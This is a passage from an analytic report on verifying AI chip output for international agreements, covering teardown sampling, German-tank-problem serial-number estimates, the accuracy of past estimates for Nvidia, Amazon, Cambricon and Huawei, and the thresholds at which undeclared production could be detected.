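Missing a die is a bigger risk, because counting the 910C as one die instead of two would halve the estimate of wafers used. Stacked dies are harder to spot because one hides the other. Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, describes a teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro phone processor that found two stacked dies. If an AI chip used the same design, measuring it only from above would miss the lower die.

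Packaging estimates should use the size of the interposer, the slice of silicon under the logic dies and memory, rather than that of the larger outer package. Interposers are so big that a small measurement error can remove a whole row from the estimated layout. If the entire wafer were usable, it would hold 21 square interposers with 51 mm sides, but only 17 with 52 mm sides. An analyst who made that 1 mm error would estimate 170,000 packages from 10,000 CoWoS wafers instead of 210,000. Analysts should draw the layout because the formula used to count dies is unreliable for pieces this large.

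### What a few samples cannot show

Patel and colleagues say that the US government, TechInsights and others had examined Ascend 910B and 910C chips by April 2025, and that every chip examined contained TSMC dies. But SMIC was making Ascend dies too. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) includes dies from both foundries in its estimate of Huawei's output, though other analysts dispute that estimate.

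A random sample has to be fairly large to rule out a second supplier. If SMIC had made the dies in 26 per cent of the chips, ten chips chosen at random would still have about a 5 per cent chance of all containing TSMC dies. To have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a supplier with a 5 per cent share, a laboratory would need to examine 59 chips, which would cost about $1.5 million at $25,000 each. Chips bought from dealers are not a random sample, because several may come from one batch. A treaty could let inspectors choose chips at random from declared data centres.

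Teardowns can also come late. About two years passed between the 910B's first appearance in servers and the public report of TSMC's involvement, which was long enough for Huawei to obtain millions of dies.

A state can also make samples harder to get. On 9 October 2025, six days after Bloomberg's report on the 910C, China put TechInsights on its unreliable entity list. China Daily's *China adds 14 foreign entities to unreliable entity list* (2025) reports that people and organisations in China may no longer do business with the listed companies or send them data. The teardown may not have been the reason, because China listed 13 other foreign entities that day during a wider trade dispute.

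Laboratories can still buy Chinese chips through other channels, and phone processors are easy to find because they are sold to the public. But AI chips that go straight from a factory to a state facility may never reach a laboratory.

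## Estimating output from serial numbers

If a factory numbers its chips consecutively, an analyst can estimate how many it has made from the serial numbers on a random sample. With a sample of 20 chips, the estimate is usually within about 5 per cent of the true total. Allied analysts used serial numbers to estimate German tank production in the Second World War, and their estimates were far closer to the true figures than those from conventional intelligence.

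The method is harder to use on AI chips, because their makers may not number them consecutively. An international agreement could instead require every chip to carry a registered number. A single chip with an unregistered number would then be evidence of undeclared production.

### How the Allies counted German tanks

German manufacturers marked their equipment with serial numbers, and often with date codes, to trace defects and supply the right spare parts. In early 1943, the Economic Warfare Division of the American embassy in London began using these markings to estimate German production. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) describes the work and compares the estimates with German records that became available after the war.

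The division began with about 2,000 tyre markings that British experts had collected from crashed aircraft and from supply dumps in North Africa. Each tyre's month and year of manufacture were marked in a two-letter code, so buyers couldn't tell its age. Some codes were easy to break. The tyre maker Phoenix, for example, used the twelve letters of "Fonix Hamburg" for the months. Once the analysts knew the dates, they could work out how far the serial numbers had advanced each month.

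In July 1944, the division estimated that Germany had made 175,500 tyres a month in early 1943. German records gave an average of 186,100 for that year. Allied agencies using other methods had estimated between 900,000 and 1.2 million.

The division collected about 1,200 tank chassis numbers, many from captured log books, repair records and spare-parts lists. The table gives monthly tank production, as reproduced in *A Bayesian treatment of the German tank problem* (Simon, 2023).

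| Month | True output (German records) | Estimate from serial numbers | Estimate from conventional intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 1,000 |
| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 1,550 |
| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 1,550 |

The serial-number estimate was 39 per cent too high for the first month, 10 per cent too low for the second and 4 per cent too low for the third. The conventional estimates were 4.5 to 8.2 times the true figures.

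Three months is a small sample, but Ruggles and Brodie also compared estimates for seven kinds of equipment with the German figures. They judged more than 90 per cent of the estimates accurate enough to be useful, and found that those with large errors were all too low. This is a concern for an analyst looking for undeclared chips, because an underestimate can make a false declaration look true.

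### The formula

Suppose a factory numbers its chips consecutively from 1 to an unknown total *N*. An analyst sees a random sample of *k* chips, and the highest number in the sample is *m*. The factory must have made at least *m* chips, and probably made somewhat more.

The unseen numbers below *m* fall into *k* gaps, one before the lowest number seen and one between each pair of neighbours. Those gaps contain *m* − *k* numbers in total, so the average gap is (*m* − *k*)/*k*, or *m*/*k* − 1. In a random sample, the gap above the highest number is the same size on average as the others. The analyst therefore adds one more gap:

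estimated output = *m* + *m*/*k* − 1

Clark, Gonye and Miller (2021), in *Lessons from the German Tank Problem*, reach the same formula by calculating the average value of the highest number over all possible samples:

average highest number = *k*(*N* + 1)/(*k* + 1)

Putting the observed *m* in place of the average and solving for *N* gives the estimate.

If an analyst sees 20 AI chips and the highest serial number is 190,000, the average gap between serial numbers is about 9,500. Adding that gap to the highest number gives an estimated output of about 199,500 chips.

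The analyst can also calculate an upper bound. The chance that all *k* chips have numbers no higher than *m* is about (*m*/*N*)^*k*. Setting this to 5 per cent gives:

95% upper bound = *m* × 20^(1/*k*)

For the 20 chips, the bound is about 221,000. If the factory had made more than that, a random sample of 20 would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of containing no serial number above 190,000.

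In the table below, the typical error is the standard deviation of the estimate as a percentage of true output.

| Chips seen | Typical error | Upper bound, compared with highest number seen |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 82% higher |
| 10 | 9% | 35% higher |
| 20 | 5% | 16% higher |
| 50 | 2% | 6% higher |
| 100 | 1% | 3% higher |

The error shrinks quickly because it is about the size of one gap between sampled serial numbers, and doubling the sample halves the average gap. For most estimates based on an average, halving the error takes four times as many observations. An analyst who estimated output by doubling the average serial number would typically be wrong by 13 per cent with 20 chips and by 6 per cent with 100.

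Larger production runs need larger samples to keep the error to the same number of chips. If a factory made 4 million chips, the typical error would be about 190,000 with a sample of 20. Reducing it to 10,000, the bottom of Baker's range for a serious violation, would take a sample of about 400. That is still practical if the analyst can read the serial numbers from labels or inventory lists.

Simon shows how to combine the serial numbers with what the analyst already believes about output. If the analyst first treated all totals as equally likely, they would conclude from the 20 chips that there was about a 6 per cent chance that the factory had made more than 220,000. If the company's revenue ruled out more than 210,000, the analyst could put the total between 190,000 and 210,000.

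The factory may not have started at 1. In that case, Clark and colleagues use the spread *s*, which is the highest number seen minus the lowest:

estimated output = *s*(1 + 2/(*k* − 1)) − 1

If the lowest of 20 serial numbers is 510,000 and the highest is 690,000, the estimated output is about 199,000. The typical error rises from about 5 per cent to about 7 per cent because the analyst has to estimate both ends of the series.

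An analyst can also use this version to check one year's declaration. If the chips have manufacturing dates, the analyst can apply the formula to only those made that year.

### When the assumptions fail

Both formulas assume that the serial numbers are consecutive and form a single series, and that every chip is equally likely to be in the sample. The table shows roughly what an analyst with 20 chips would estimate if a factory or group of factories had made 200,000 chips.

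| Problem | Estimated output |
|---|---|
| The factory skips 40 of every 100 numbers | 333,000 |
| The series starts at 500,001, but the analyst assumes 1 | 725,000 |
| The company picks numbers at random from 1 to 10 million | 10 million |
| Two factories each use the numbers 1 to 100,000 | 100,000 |
| One factory starts at 1 and the other at 900,001 | 1 million |
| The sample leaves out the newest quarter of the chips | 150,000 |
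| All 20 chips come from one batch of 2,000, and the analyst uses the spread | 2,000 |

The wartime analysts faced several of these problems. German tank makers received bands of chassis numbers from a central authority and never put two models in the same block of 100. When a factory changed models, it left the rest of the block unused.

The analysts measured these gaps from the last two digits of the serial numbers. If factories had used every number, about a quarter of the sample would have fallen in each quarter of the 100-number blocks. For the Mark II tank, 42 per cent fell in the lowest quarter and 10 per cent in the highest. If the factories had used every number in the lowest quarter, they had used about 60 of every 100 overall, and ignoring the gaps would have made the estimate about two-thirds too high.

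Other parts had simpler numbering. The gearbox numbers for each type of tank formed one or two unbroken series, so analysts could estimate output from a few tanks. By January 1945, they knew how many Panther tanks Germany had made the previous November.

Before the Normandy landings, Allied analysts estimated Panther production from the wheels of two tanks. The rubber tyres on the wheels carried the numbers of the moulds used to make them. For one tyre maker, the analysts added the average gap between mould numbers, about 3, to the highest number, 77, and estimated that it had 80 moulds. British manufacturers told them how many tyres a mould could produce. From this, they estimated that Germany was making 270 Panthers a month by February 1944, compared with 276 in German records.

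Because several factories made the tanks, the analysts separated the serial numbers by manufacturer. From 1940, tank makers replaced their names with three-letter codes, but many could still be identified because they kept the same style of nameplate or the same inspector's stamp. Krupp's Magdeburg plant filed its name off the old plates and stamped the code on them.

*The German Tank Problem with Multiple Factories* (2024) gives a general method for estimating total output when each factory has its own range of serial numbers. The method works well when there are few factories relative to the sample size. When the sample is small, knowing the gaps between the ranges makes the estimate far more accurate, so a state that wanted to hide its output would have good reason to keep its numbering system secret.

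Biased samples caused some of the worst wartime errors. Field teams paid so little attention to assault guns that the division underestimated production by 71 per cent in 1942 and 62 per cent in 1943. Its first estimate for the V-2 rocket was 65 per cent too low, because Germany had numbered its experimental rockets separately and had not fired them at England or Belgium. An estimate could miss AI chips made for a secret government facility in the same way.

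The estimate for the V-1 flying bomb was too high because analysts counted components. They estimated production of 18,000 in June and July 1944, but a shortage of sheet metal had probably kept the true number to 6,000 or fewer. An analyst who counted logic dies could make the same mistake if a shortage of packaging or memory kept many dies from becoming finished chips.

Enthusiasts later applied the formula to the Commodore 64, a home computer launched in 1982, and estimated that Commodore had built about 12.5 million. That matches the lower estimates from other sources, but the true number is uncertain, so this is a weaker test of the formula than the comparison with German records.

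### Using the method on AI chips

Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia's and Huawei's output start from revenue or from other analysts' figures. Serial numbers could provide a separate check, but an analyst would first have to find out how each company numbers its products.

AI chips and servers have serial numbers, and sellers can link some of them to particular shipments, as Gigabyte did when it traced its servers to a Malaysian customer. But the numbers may not be consecutive. A serial number might combine a factory code, a date and a short count, so that every factory starts a new series each week. The analyst would then have to estimate the output for each series separately and add up the estimates. Advanced AI chips also contain unique cryptographic keys, but these cannot be used to estimate output because they have to be unpredictable.

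The analyst could study the numbering as the wartime division studied tyres, by collecting a few hundred Nvidia or Huawei modules with known manufacturing dates. Numbers that rose steadily with date would suggest a single series, while clusters in the last digits would suggest unused blocks. The analyst would also need to know whether each number belonged to a package, a circuit board or a server, because one server often contains eight chips.

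Cambricon would make a good test case because it publishes how many chips it makes. An analyst could estimate the output of each Cambricon model from serial numbers and compare the total with the company's figure. A close match would show that the method worked for Cambricon, though Huawei might number its chips differently.

The analyst would not need to open the chips, as a laboratory does for a teardown, so samples could come from several places:

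- **Repairs.** One American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45 per cent of its 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs a year, according to a study cited in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. At that rate, a million GPUs would yield 4,500 serial numbers a year. But chips from a faulty batch would appear too often.
- **Resale.** Dealers' stock and photographs of labels could provide numbers cheaply. Used chips tend to be older, so the estimate would probably be too low, and many might come from one data centre.
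- **Inspections.** Inspectors in a data centre could choose chips at random and read their numbers. They would still miss any chips in undeclared data centres.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* suggests that inspectors looking for tampering should choose chips by their unique identifiers. For estimating output, choosing racks and positions at random would be better, because inspectors who chose identifiers from the operator's list would never select a chip that the operator had left off it.

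Labels are also easy to fake. In the alleged Super Micro plot, the defendants used non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers to replace equipment they had already shipped to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests using serial numbers for a quick first check, then switching on the chip and confirming its identity with its cryptographic key.

### Requiring registered numbers

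An agreement could remove the uncertainty about numbering by specifying how chips are numbered. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests requiring AI chips to have unique identifiers. Scher and Thiergart describe a register of each chip's owner and location, which the parties would update after every sale.

If the agreement also required consecutive numbers, a state could declare the range it had used. Suppose it declared 800,000 chips, numbered 1 to 800,000. A genuine chip numbered 812,406 would contradict the declaration, and inspectors would not have to estimate anything.

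If the state had made 900,000 chips and mixed the extra ones with the rest, one chip in nine would have a serial number outside the range. Inspectors would need to check 26 randomly chosen chips for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of these. If the state had hidden 10,000 chips, they would need to check 242.

Registered numbers could also make it harder to declare working chips as scrap. If a factory numbered each package before testing it, the state would have to list the numbers of the packages that failed. Finding a chip with one of those numbers running in a data centre would then be evidence of a false declaration.

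A careful cheat would give undeclared chips the same serial numbers as declared ones. If 100,000 of the 900,000 chips were such copies, inspectors would have to check about 5,000 chips at random for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one matching pair. A register of locations would make this much easier, because a single chip would look suspicious if its number were registered to a different data centre. Checking a chip's cryptographic key could expose a copied label even if inspectors never found the other chip.

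A state could also claim that an unregistered chip was made before the agreement. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose a census of existing chips based on chipmakers' records and any government registers. They expect it to cover nearly all data-centre chips, since a few multinational companies own most of them, but warn that governments could press companies to falsify their records.

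Aarne and Petrie also propose randomly inspecting chip factories for unregistered AI chips on the production line, which could catch chips bound for secret data centres.

Chipmakers could reasonably object to consecutive numbers, because competitors and investors could use the tank formula to estimate their sales. Customers might also object to a register that revealed how many chips they owned and where. Cost is a weaker objection, because chipmakers already number their products, and Aarne and Petrie expect a register to be cheap to manage.

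The agreement could protect sales figures by letting companies use random serial numbers and give inspectors a confidential list of them. Any chip whose number was missing from the list would still be evidence of undeclared production. The state would have to submit the list before inspectors chose their sample, so that it could not add numbers after a suspicious chip turned up. Companies recalling a faulty batch would have to look up individual numbers instead of announcing a range.

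If chips carried nonconsecutive serial numbers recorded in a confidential list, outside analysts could no longer estimate output from a few labels, but inspectors with the list would lose very little. A confidential list is therefore better than consecutive numbers for an agreement that gives inspectors access to chips. Consecutive numbers would be more useful if the other parties had no inspectors and had to rely on whatever chips they could find.

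## How accurate past estimates have been

Chip companies occasionally announce how many AI chips they have sold, which lets analysts check outside estimates. Nvidia, Amazon and Cambricon have published figures detailed enough for this. The estimates came within about 5 per cent of the totals for Nvidia and Cambricon, but one estimate for Amazon was 79 per cent too high.

Some of these comparisons are not fair tests, because an analyst who already knows the company's figure can adjust a model until it fits. The table shows which estimates came before the company's figure. Most of the figures come from Epoch AI's methodology for its chip sales dataset.

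| Chips and period | Estimate | Made by | Company's figure | Error | Made before the disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper, to October 2025 | 4.3 million | Epoch AI, January 2026 | 4 million | +8% | No |
| Nvidia Blackwell, to October 2025 | 2.54 million | Epoch AI, January 2026 | 3 million | −15% | No |
| Both Nvidia generations | 6.84 million | Epoch AI, January 2026 | 7 million | −2% | No |
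| Amazon Trainium2, made in 2025 | 1.1 million | Morgan Stanley, February 2025 | About 1.1 million (derived) | About 0% | Yes |
| Amazon Trainium2, to end of 2025 | 2.5 million | Epoch AI, early January 2026 | 1.4 million | +79% | Yes |
| Amazon Trainium2, to end of 2025 | 1.9 million | Epoch AI, revised text of early 2026 | 1.4 million | +36% | Probably not |
| Cambricon AI chips, 2024 | 25,000–26,000 | IDC and others, undated | About 25,000 (derived) | 0 to +4% | Unclear |
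| Cambricon AI chips, 2025 | 116,000 | IDC, 2026 | About 110,000 (derived) | +5% | Unclear |

The companies did not publish the figures marked "derived". Epoch AI worked them out from other numbers that the companies did publish.

### Nvidia's total and its two generations

Epoch AI's combined estimate for Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips was closer to Jensen Huang's figures than its estimate for either generation alone. This is partly because the model starts from Nvidia's published revenue. If an analyst assigns too much of that revenue to Hopper, too little is left for Blackwell, and the two errors partly cancel in the total.

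A wrong split between Hopper and Blackwell can explain only some of the Blackwell error. The 300,000 extra Hopper chips would have cost about $8.4 billion at $28,000 each. Moving that money to Blackwell would buy 210,000 more chips at $40,000 and raise the Blackwell count to 2.75 million, still 250,000 short. An average Blackwell price about 8 per cent lower would close the rest of the gap. Epoch AI accepts that its Blackwell prices may be slightly too high, since it used the prices of the most expensive versions.

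The total was close partly by luck. The estimate assigned too much revenue to the cheaper generation, which added about 90,000 chips to the total and offset some of the error from the Blackwell price. With the right revenue split, the total would have been 4 per cent too low instead of 2 per cent.

Huang's figures were round numbers, which limits how precisely anyone can measure the error. If he rounded to the nearest million, the true number of Hopper chips was between 3.5 and 4.5 million, and Epoch AI's estimate may have been exactly right. Rounding cannot fully explain the low Blackwell estimate. Huang gave the Blackwell figure as 6 million dies, and even 5.5 million dies would mean 2.75 million packages, well above Epoch AI's 2.54 million. Together, these ranges mean Nvidia could have shipped between 6.25 and 7.75 million chips, so Epoch AI's total could be up to 12 per cent too low or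 9 per cent too high.

Huang also said that the 4 million Hopper chips had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI estimates from Nvidia's accounts that Hopper revenue was about $126 billion. At $25,000 each, that would be about 5 million chips, a difference too large to be due to rounding. Server sales and cheaper data-centre GPUs may account for some of the extra $26 billion, but Epoch AI could not fully explain it.

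### Fitting the model to the disclosure

In January 2026, Epoch AI found a mistake in its code that had made Nvidia's 2024 and 2025 prices higher than intended. Correcting it raised the Hopper count above Huang's figure. According to Epoch AI's changelog, it then increased its price assumptions slightly, which left the cumulative count almost unchanged.

This was a sensible way to get the best estimate of Hopper sales, but the remaining 8 per cent error does not show how well the method works without a disclosure. SemiAnalysis had put the average price of an H100 or H200 at $24,000 in 2024. An analyst who divided $126 billion by that price would have estimated 5.25 million Hopper chips, 31 per cent more than Huang's figure.

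Epoch AI also knew the Blackwell figure in advance, but that comparison is more informative because Epoch AI chose not to close the 15 per cent gap.

Later agreement on Hopper would not be an independent test either. A better test would use a published prediction that the analyst had not revised. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will sell 5.9 million AI chips in 2026. If Nvidia later gives a figure for that year, an analyst should compare it with this estimate, not a revised one.

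Estimates from 2023 and 2024 are hard to check in the same way. In February 2025, Reuters reported that analysts estimated Nvidia had shipped about 1 million H20s in 2024. Huang's totals left out China, where Nvidia sold the H20, so they cannot be used to confirm that estimate.

### Amazon's chips

Amazon announced on 5 February 2026 that over 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed". A month earlier, Epoch AI had published an estimate of 2.5 million, based on the apparent size of Amazon's data centres. Epoch AI cut its estimate to 1.4 million in March.

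The methodology now includes a version of the data-centre model that gives 1.9 million, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 2.7 million. Amazon's figure falls inside the interval, but this is weak evidence that the interval was well chosen, because Epoch AI appears to have published this version after the announcement. The earlier estimate of 2.5 million is the fairer test, and an interval of Epoch AI's usual width around it, from about 1.7 to 3.75 million, would have missed Amazon's figure.

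Overcounting at one site could explain most of the error in the 1.9 million version. Epoch AI estimated that the Indiana site had 714,000 chips in late December, but Amazon had confirmed only "nearly" 500,000 in October. If the site still had 500,000 in December, it and the Mississippi site together had about 820,000, or 59 per cent of Amazon's total, which is almost exactly the middle of the range Epoch AI assumed for their share. Alternatively, the site count may have been right and the assumed share too low.

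Amazon's figure is also for early February, when it may have had more chips than at the end of December, and it may leave out chips that were not yet running. Epoch AI suggests allowing about 10 per cent for these uncertainties.

An earlier forecast by Morgan Stanley was much more accurate. In February 2025, the bank used TSMC's packaging allocations to predict that TSMC would make 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. Epoch AI thinks about a fifth of the 1.4 million were from 2024, which leaves 1.1 million for 2025. If the true share was between 15 and 25 per cent, the forecast was within 8 per cent of the actual number. However, one success could be luck, and there is no disclosure against which to test the bank's forecast of 180,000 Trainium3 chips for the same year.

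The research firm Omdia estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million AI chips in 2024. If about 300,000 of these were Trainium2s, the other million were Trainium1s and Inferentias, which are older Amazon designs. SemiAnalysis's production estimates imply only about 200,000 older chips, and Amazon has not published a number that would resolve this fivefold disagreement. The disagreement matters less for computing power, since each older chip has roughly 30 per cent of a Trainium2's performance.

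### Cambricon's unit counts

Cambricon publishes unit counts, so it should be the easiest company to check. Its 2025 annual report says production grew by 409.84 per cent to 127,673 chips, which implies the company made about 25,042 in 2024. Analysts had estimated that Cambricon shipped 25,000 to 26,000 Siyuan 590s, its main AI chip, in 2024.

The production figure covers all of Cambricon's chips, which makes the match less convincing. The report also implies that Cambricon sold about 38,900 chips in 2024, nearly 13,900 more than it made. Epoch AI assumes that the 25,042 chips made that year were all Siyuan 590s, and that the extra sales were small, cheap chips used outside data centres. It made these assumptions partly because they fit the analysts' estimates. But if some of the 25,042 were small chips, Cambricon made fewer Siyuan 590s than Epoch AI assumes.

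Cambricon's 2024 revenue from data-centre products is also consistent with a lower number. At the 2025 average price of 58,760 yuan, it would correspond to about 20,000 AI chips, and the analysts' estimates would be 26 to 31 per cent too high. Epoch AI's count is right only if the average price rose by 26 per cent from 2024 to 2025. That is possible, because Cambricon's main customer in 2024 could probably demand a discount.

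Reports about Cambricon's largest customer support the higher count of 25,000. Cambricon said one unnamed buyer accounted for 79 per cent of its 2024 revenue, and many observers think the buyer was ByteDance. ByteDance reportedly bought about 20,000 Siyuan 590s, which is 80 per cent of 25,000. On balance, 25,000 is still the better estimate, but the true error could be much larger than 4 per cent.

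IDC estimated that Cambricon shipped about 116,000 AI cards in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*. This is 5 per cent above Epoch AI's count of AI chips and 1 per cent below Cambricon's total sales of 117,436, which include the small chips. IDC may have used the company's total, in which case the close match would not be evidence of IDC's accuracy.

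### The range of estimates for Huawei

Huawei has not published a production count that outsiders trust, so nobody can measure the error in estimates of its output. The best available check is how far the estimates differ from one another.

| Made by | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Times | 200,000 (910B only) | |
| 36kr, a Chinese technology news site | 400,000 (910B only) | |
| Bernstein, an investment research firm | 450,000 (910B only) | 700,000 |
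| SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | 507,000 | 805,000 |
| Nvidia, 2025 | 200,000–450,000 | 1,000,000 |
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | | 200,000 or fewer |
| Bloomberg | | 300,000 (910C only) |
| IDC, 2026 | | 812,000 |
| Wall Street Journal, 2026 | | About 750,000 (implied) |

Jeffrey Kessler, the official responsible for export controls, gave the Commerce Department's figure at a congressional hearing on 12 June 2025, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Three months later, Patel and colleagues called the figure "significantly off the mark".

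The two sides may have counted different things. Patel and colleagues counted finished chips with dies from either TSMC or SMIC. Kessler spoke of "production capacity", according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*, and Epoch AI suggests that he may have meant only chips made entirely in China.

The numbers allow for that explanation. SemiAnalysis's figures for 2024 and 2025 imply that Huawei's chips needed about 2 million working dies, or 2.7 million if a quarter of packages failed. Huawei had obtained an estimated 2.9 million dies from TSMC, enough for all of these chips. SMIC could also have supplied another 200,000 chips without much difficulty. At CSIS's estimate of 16 working dies per wafer, 200,000 of the two-die 910Cs would need about 33,000 SMIC wafers, or 14 per cent of a year's 7 nm output.

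But Patel and colleagues disagreed that SMIC's capacity was so small. They expected it to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but thought Huawei would not have enough high-bandwidth memory to use them all. In the quoted remarks, Kessler did not say where the dies or memory came from, so it is still a guess that the remarks referred to domestic production.

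Confusing dies with chips cannot explain the gap. SemiAnalysis's 805,000 chips contain about 1.46 million dies, so the gap would be even wider if Kessler's figure counted dies.

Both the highest and the lowest estimates came from organisations with a stake in the answer. According to The Wire China's *Nvidia Uses The Specter of Huawei to Make Its Chip Exports Case* (2026), Nvidia gave its forecast of 1 million chips to the US government while seeking permission to sell more advanced chips to China. A high estimate of Huawei's output helped Nvidia's case, while a low one suggested that Kessler's export controls were working. The House Select Committee on China (2025) cited a press report that estimates of Huawei's capacity had influenced the decision to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China.

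### What the 2026 evidence adds

Evidence from 2026 supports a total of about 800,000 Huawei chips for 2025. IDC counted 812,000. 聯合新聞網's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增* reports that people familiar with Huawei's plans told the Wall Street Journal the company expected to ship about 1.5 million chips in 2026, twice as many as the year before, which implies about 750,000 for 2025. Epoch AI's figure of 800,000 adds little evidence because it relied heavily on SemiAnalysis.

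Huawei's revenue also fits the higher estimates. It earned $7.5 billion from AI processors in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Dividing that by 805,000 chips gives about $9,300 each, close to the $8,500 that Cambricon charged for the Siyuan 590. Dividing it by 200,000 gives $37,500, more than Nvidia charged for an H100, although Huawei's chips were less powerful. Even a price of $20,000 would imply 375,000 chips.

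Given the 2026 figures, 200,000 is very unlikely to be the total for all Huawei's AI chips, though Kessler may still have been right about wholly Chinese ones.

Estimates for the whole Chinese industry show a similar difference. IDC estimated that Chinese companies shipped 1.65 million AI cards in 2025. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecast 2.123 million "high-end cloud" accelerators for 2026, a rise of 136 per cent, which implies about 900,000 in 2025. DIGITIMES probably excluded many less powerful chips that IDC counted. If China declared 900,000 AI chips, an analyst would need to know how the declaration defined them before comparing the figure with either estimate.

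### Forecasts one and two years ahead

An analyst can score a forecast of TSMC's CoWoS capacity only against a later estimate, which may also be wrong.

In March 2024, MoneyDJ forecast possibly more than 40,000 wafers a month for that December. Later estimates were 35,000 to 40,000, so the forecast was probably too high by up to 14 per cent.

SEMI Vision's forecast for the end of 2025 remains untested, because Epoch AI still uses it as its own figure for that date.

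SEMI Vision's forecast for the end of 2026, made about two years ahead, was 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month. Later estimates range from just over 106,000 to just over 130,000. The forecast's midpoint is 6 per cent below the lowest of these and 23 per cent below the highest. Morgan Stanley also raised its forecast for that date by 20 to 30 per cent. Two-year forecasts are likely to be less reliable than one-year forecasts because TSMC has more time to order extra machines after the forecast appears.

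Forecasts can be much less accurate when a company changes its design. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Chinese memory makers to supply enough high-bandwidth memory for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026. They thought Huawei would make fewer than a million chips unless it got more foreign memory. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that it will make 1.5 million.

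Epoch AI estimates that Chinese memory will supply about 240,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips, close to what Patel and colleagues expected, so this part of their forecast doesn't explain the error. Half of the 1.5 million chips are 950PRs, a new model that probably uses a slower type of memory available in much larger quantities. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory and dismissed it as unsuitable for leading AI models. Another 510,000 chips would use stockpiled or smuggled memory.

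Nvidia's forecast also looks wrong now. The company expected SMIC to be making several million 910Bs by 2027, but Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 production includes none.

Chipmakers can also be wrong about their own output, so a company's sales target is poor evidence of how many chips it made. In late 2024, Intel said it expected to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 AI chips in 2025. By mid-2025 it had written off $361 million of Gaudi inventory, and it does not seem to have published Gaudi revenue since.

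### Typical errors by type of company

For a company that regularly publishes revenue or unit counts for its AI chips, such as Nvidia or Cambricon, a reasonable working error is about 10 per cent for the yearly total and 15 per cent for a single generation. These figures assume the company has at some point disclosed a number that analysts can use to correct their prices. The Hopper calculation suggests the error could reach about 30 per cent without such a disclosure.

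Errors are larger for partly open companies such as Amazon, Google and AMD, which publish only occasional clues. Epoch AI's two Trainium2 estimates were 36 and 79 per cent too high. Morgan Stanley's forecast was much closer, but an analyst could not have known in advance which estimate to trust. A sensible range would be from about half to nearly twice the middle estimate.

Google has not published a TPU count, but revisions to outside estimates give some idea of how uncertain they are. In January 2026, Epoch AI changed its assumptions about which TPU models Google had bought and how much profit Broadcom made on them. The estimated number of chips rose by 5 per cent, but their estimated computing power rose by 36 per cent. Outside estimates of the v7's price ranged from $8,000 to $13,000, enough to change the estimated number of chips by more than 60 per cent.

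For a closed company such as Huawei, estimates published during the year can differ by a factor of five, as they did for 2025. A year later, most were between 750,000 and 812,000, but this only shows that analysts agreed, and they could all still be wrong. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Huawei's 2025 output is 450,000 to 620,000 H100-equivalents, or about 16 per cent either side of the midpoint. That is too narrow for a company with no trusted disclosure, given that estimates for Amazon were wrong by much more.

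## How large an undeclared output public data could reveal

Suppose a state's plants make 8 million AI chips a year. An outside estimate with a typical error of 10 per cent would reliably expose a false declaration only if the declaration left out about 2.6 million chips or more. Even with an error of 3 per cent, which would be unusually good, the state could leave out almost 800,000 without being reliably detected. Scher and Thiergart use 100,000 H100s as an example of what a large training run might need, and both thresholds are many times that number.

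Analysts can detect a smaller undeclared output by combining sources or by watching for several years, but only to the extent that the errors in those sources or years are unrelated. Neither method would detect output from a plant that is missing from the estimates.

### From error to detection threshold

The standard error of an estimate is the typical size of its error. If errors follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of estimates fall within one standard error of the true value.

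An analyst subtracts the declared number from the estimated number and raises an alarm if the gap is too large. The false alarm rate is the share of honest declarations that would trigger the alarm. The detection probability is the chance of an alarm when the state has left out a given number of chips.

If the declaration is honest, the estimate will exceed it by more than 1.645 standard errors only 5 per cent of the time. Putting the alarm level there gives a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. If the state has left out some chips, the gap will be that number on average, with the same scatter around it. To trigger the alarm 95 per cent of the time, the missing number must be another 1.645 standard errors above the alarm level:

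detection threshold = (1.645 + 1.645) × standard error ≈ 3.3 × standard error

The table applies this to an output of 8 million chips.

| Standard error | Alarm level | Detection threshold | Threshold in 100,000-chip clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,320,000 | 2,630,000 | 26 |
| 5% | 660,000 | 1,320,000 | 13 |
| 3% | 390,000 | 790,000 | 8 |
| 1% | 130,000 | 260,000 | 2.6 |
| 0.38% | 50,000 | 100,000 | 1 |

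With a 10 per cent standard error, a state that hid 100,000 chips would trigger the alarm about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for an honest state. The check would therefore be almost useless for detecting a single cluster. With a 3 per cent standard error, the chance of catching the state would rise only to 11 per cent.

Accepting more mistakes lowers the threshold. If the parties accepted a false alarm rate of 20 per cent and a detection probability of 80 per cent, the multiplier would fall from 3.3 to 1.7, and the threshold at a 10 per cent standard error would be about 1.35 million chips. But even at a 5 per cent false alarm rate, a body that checked ten honest declarations a year would have a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm each year.

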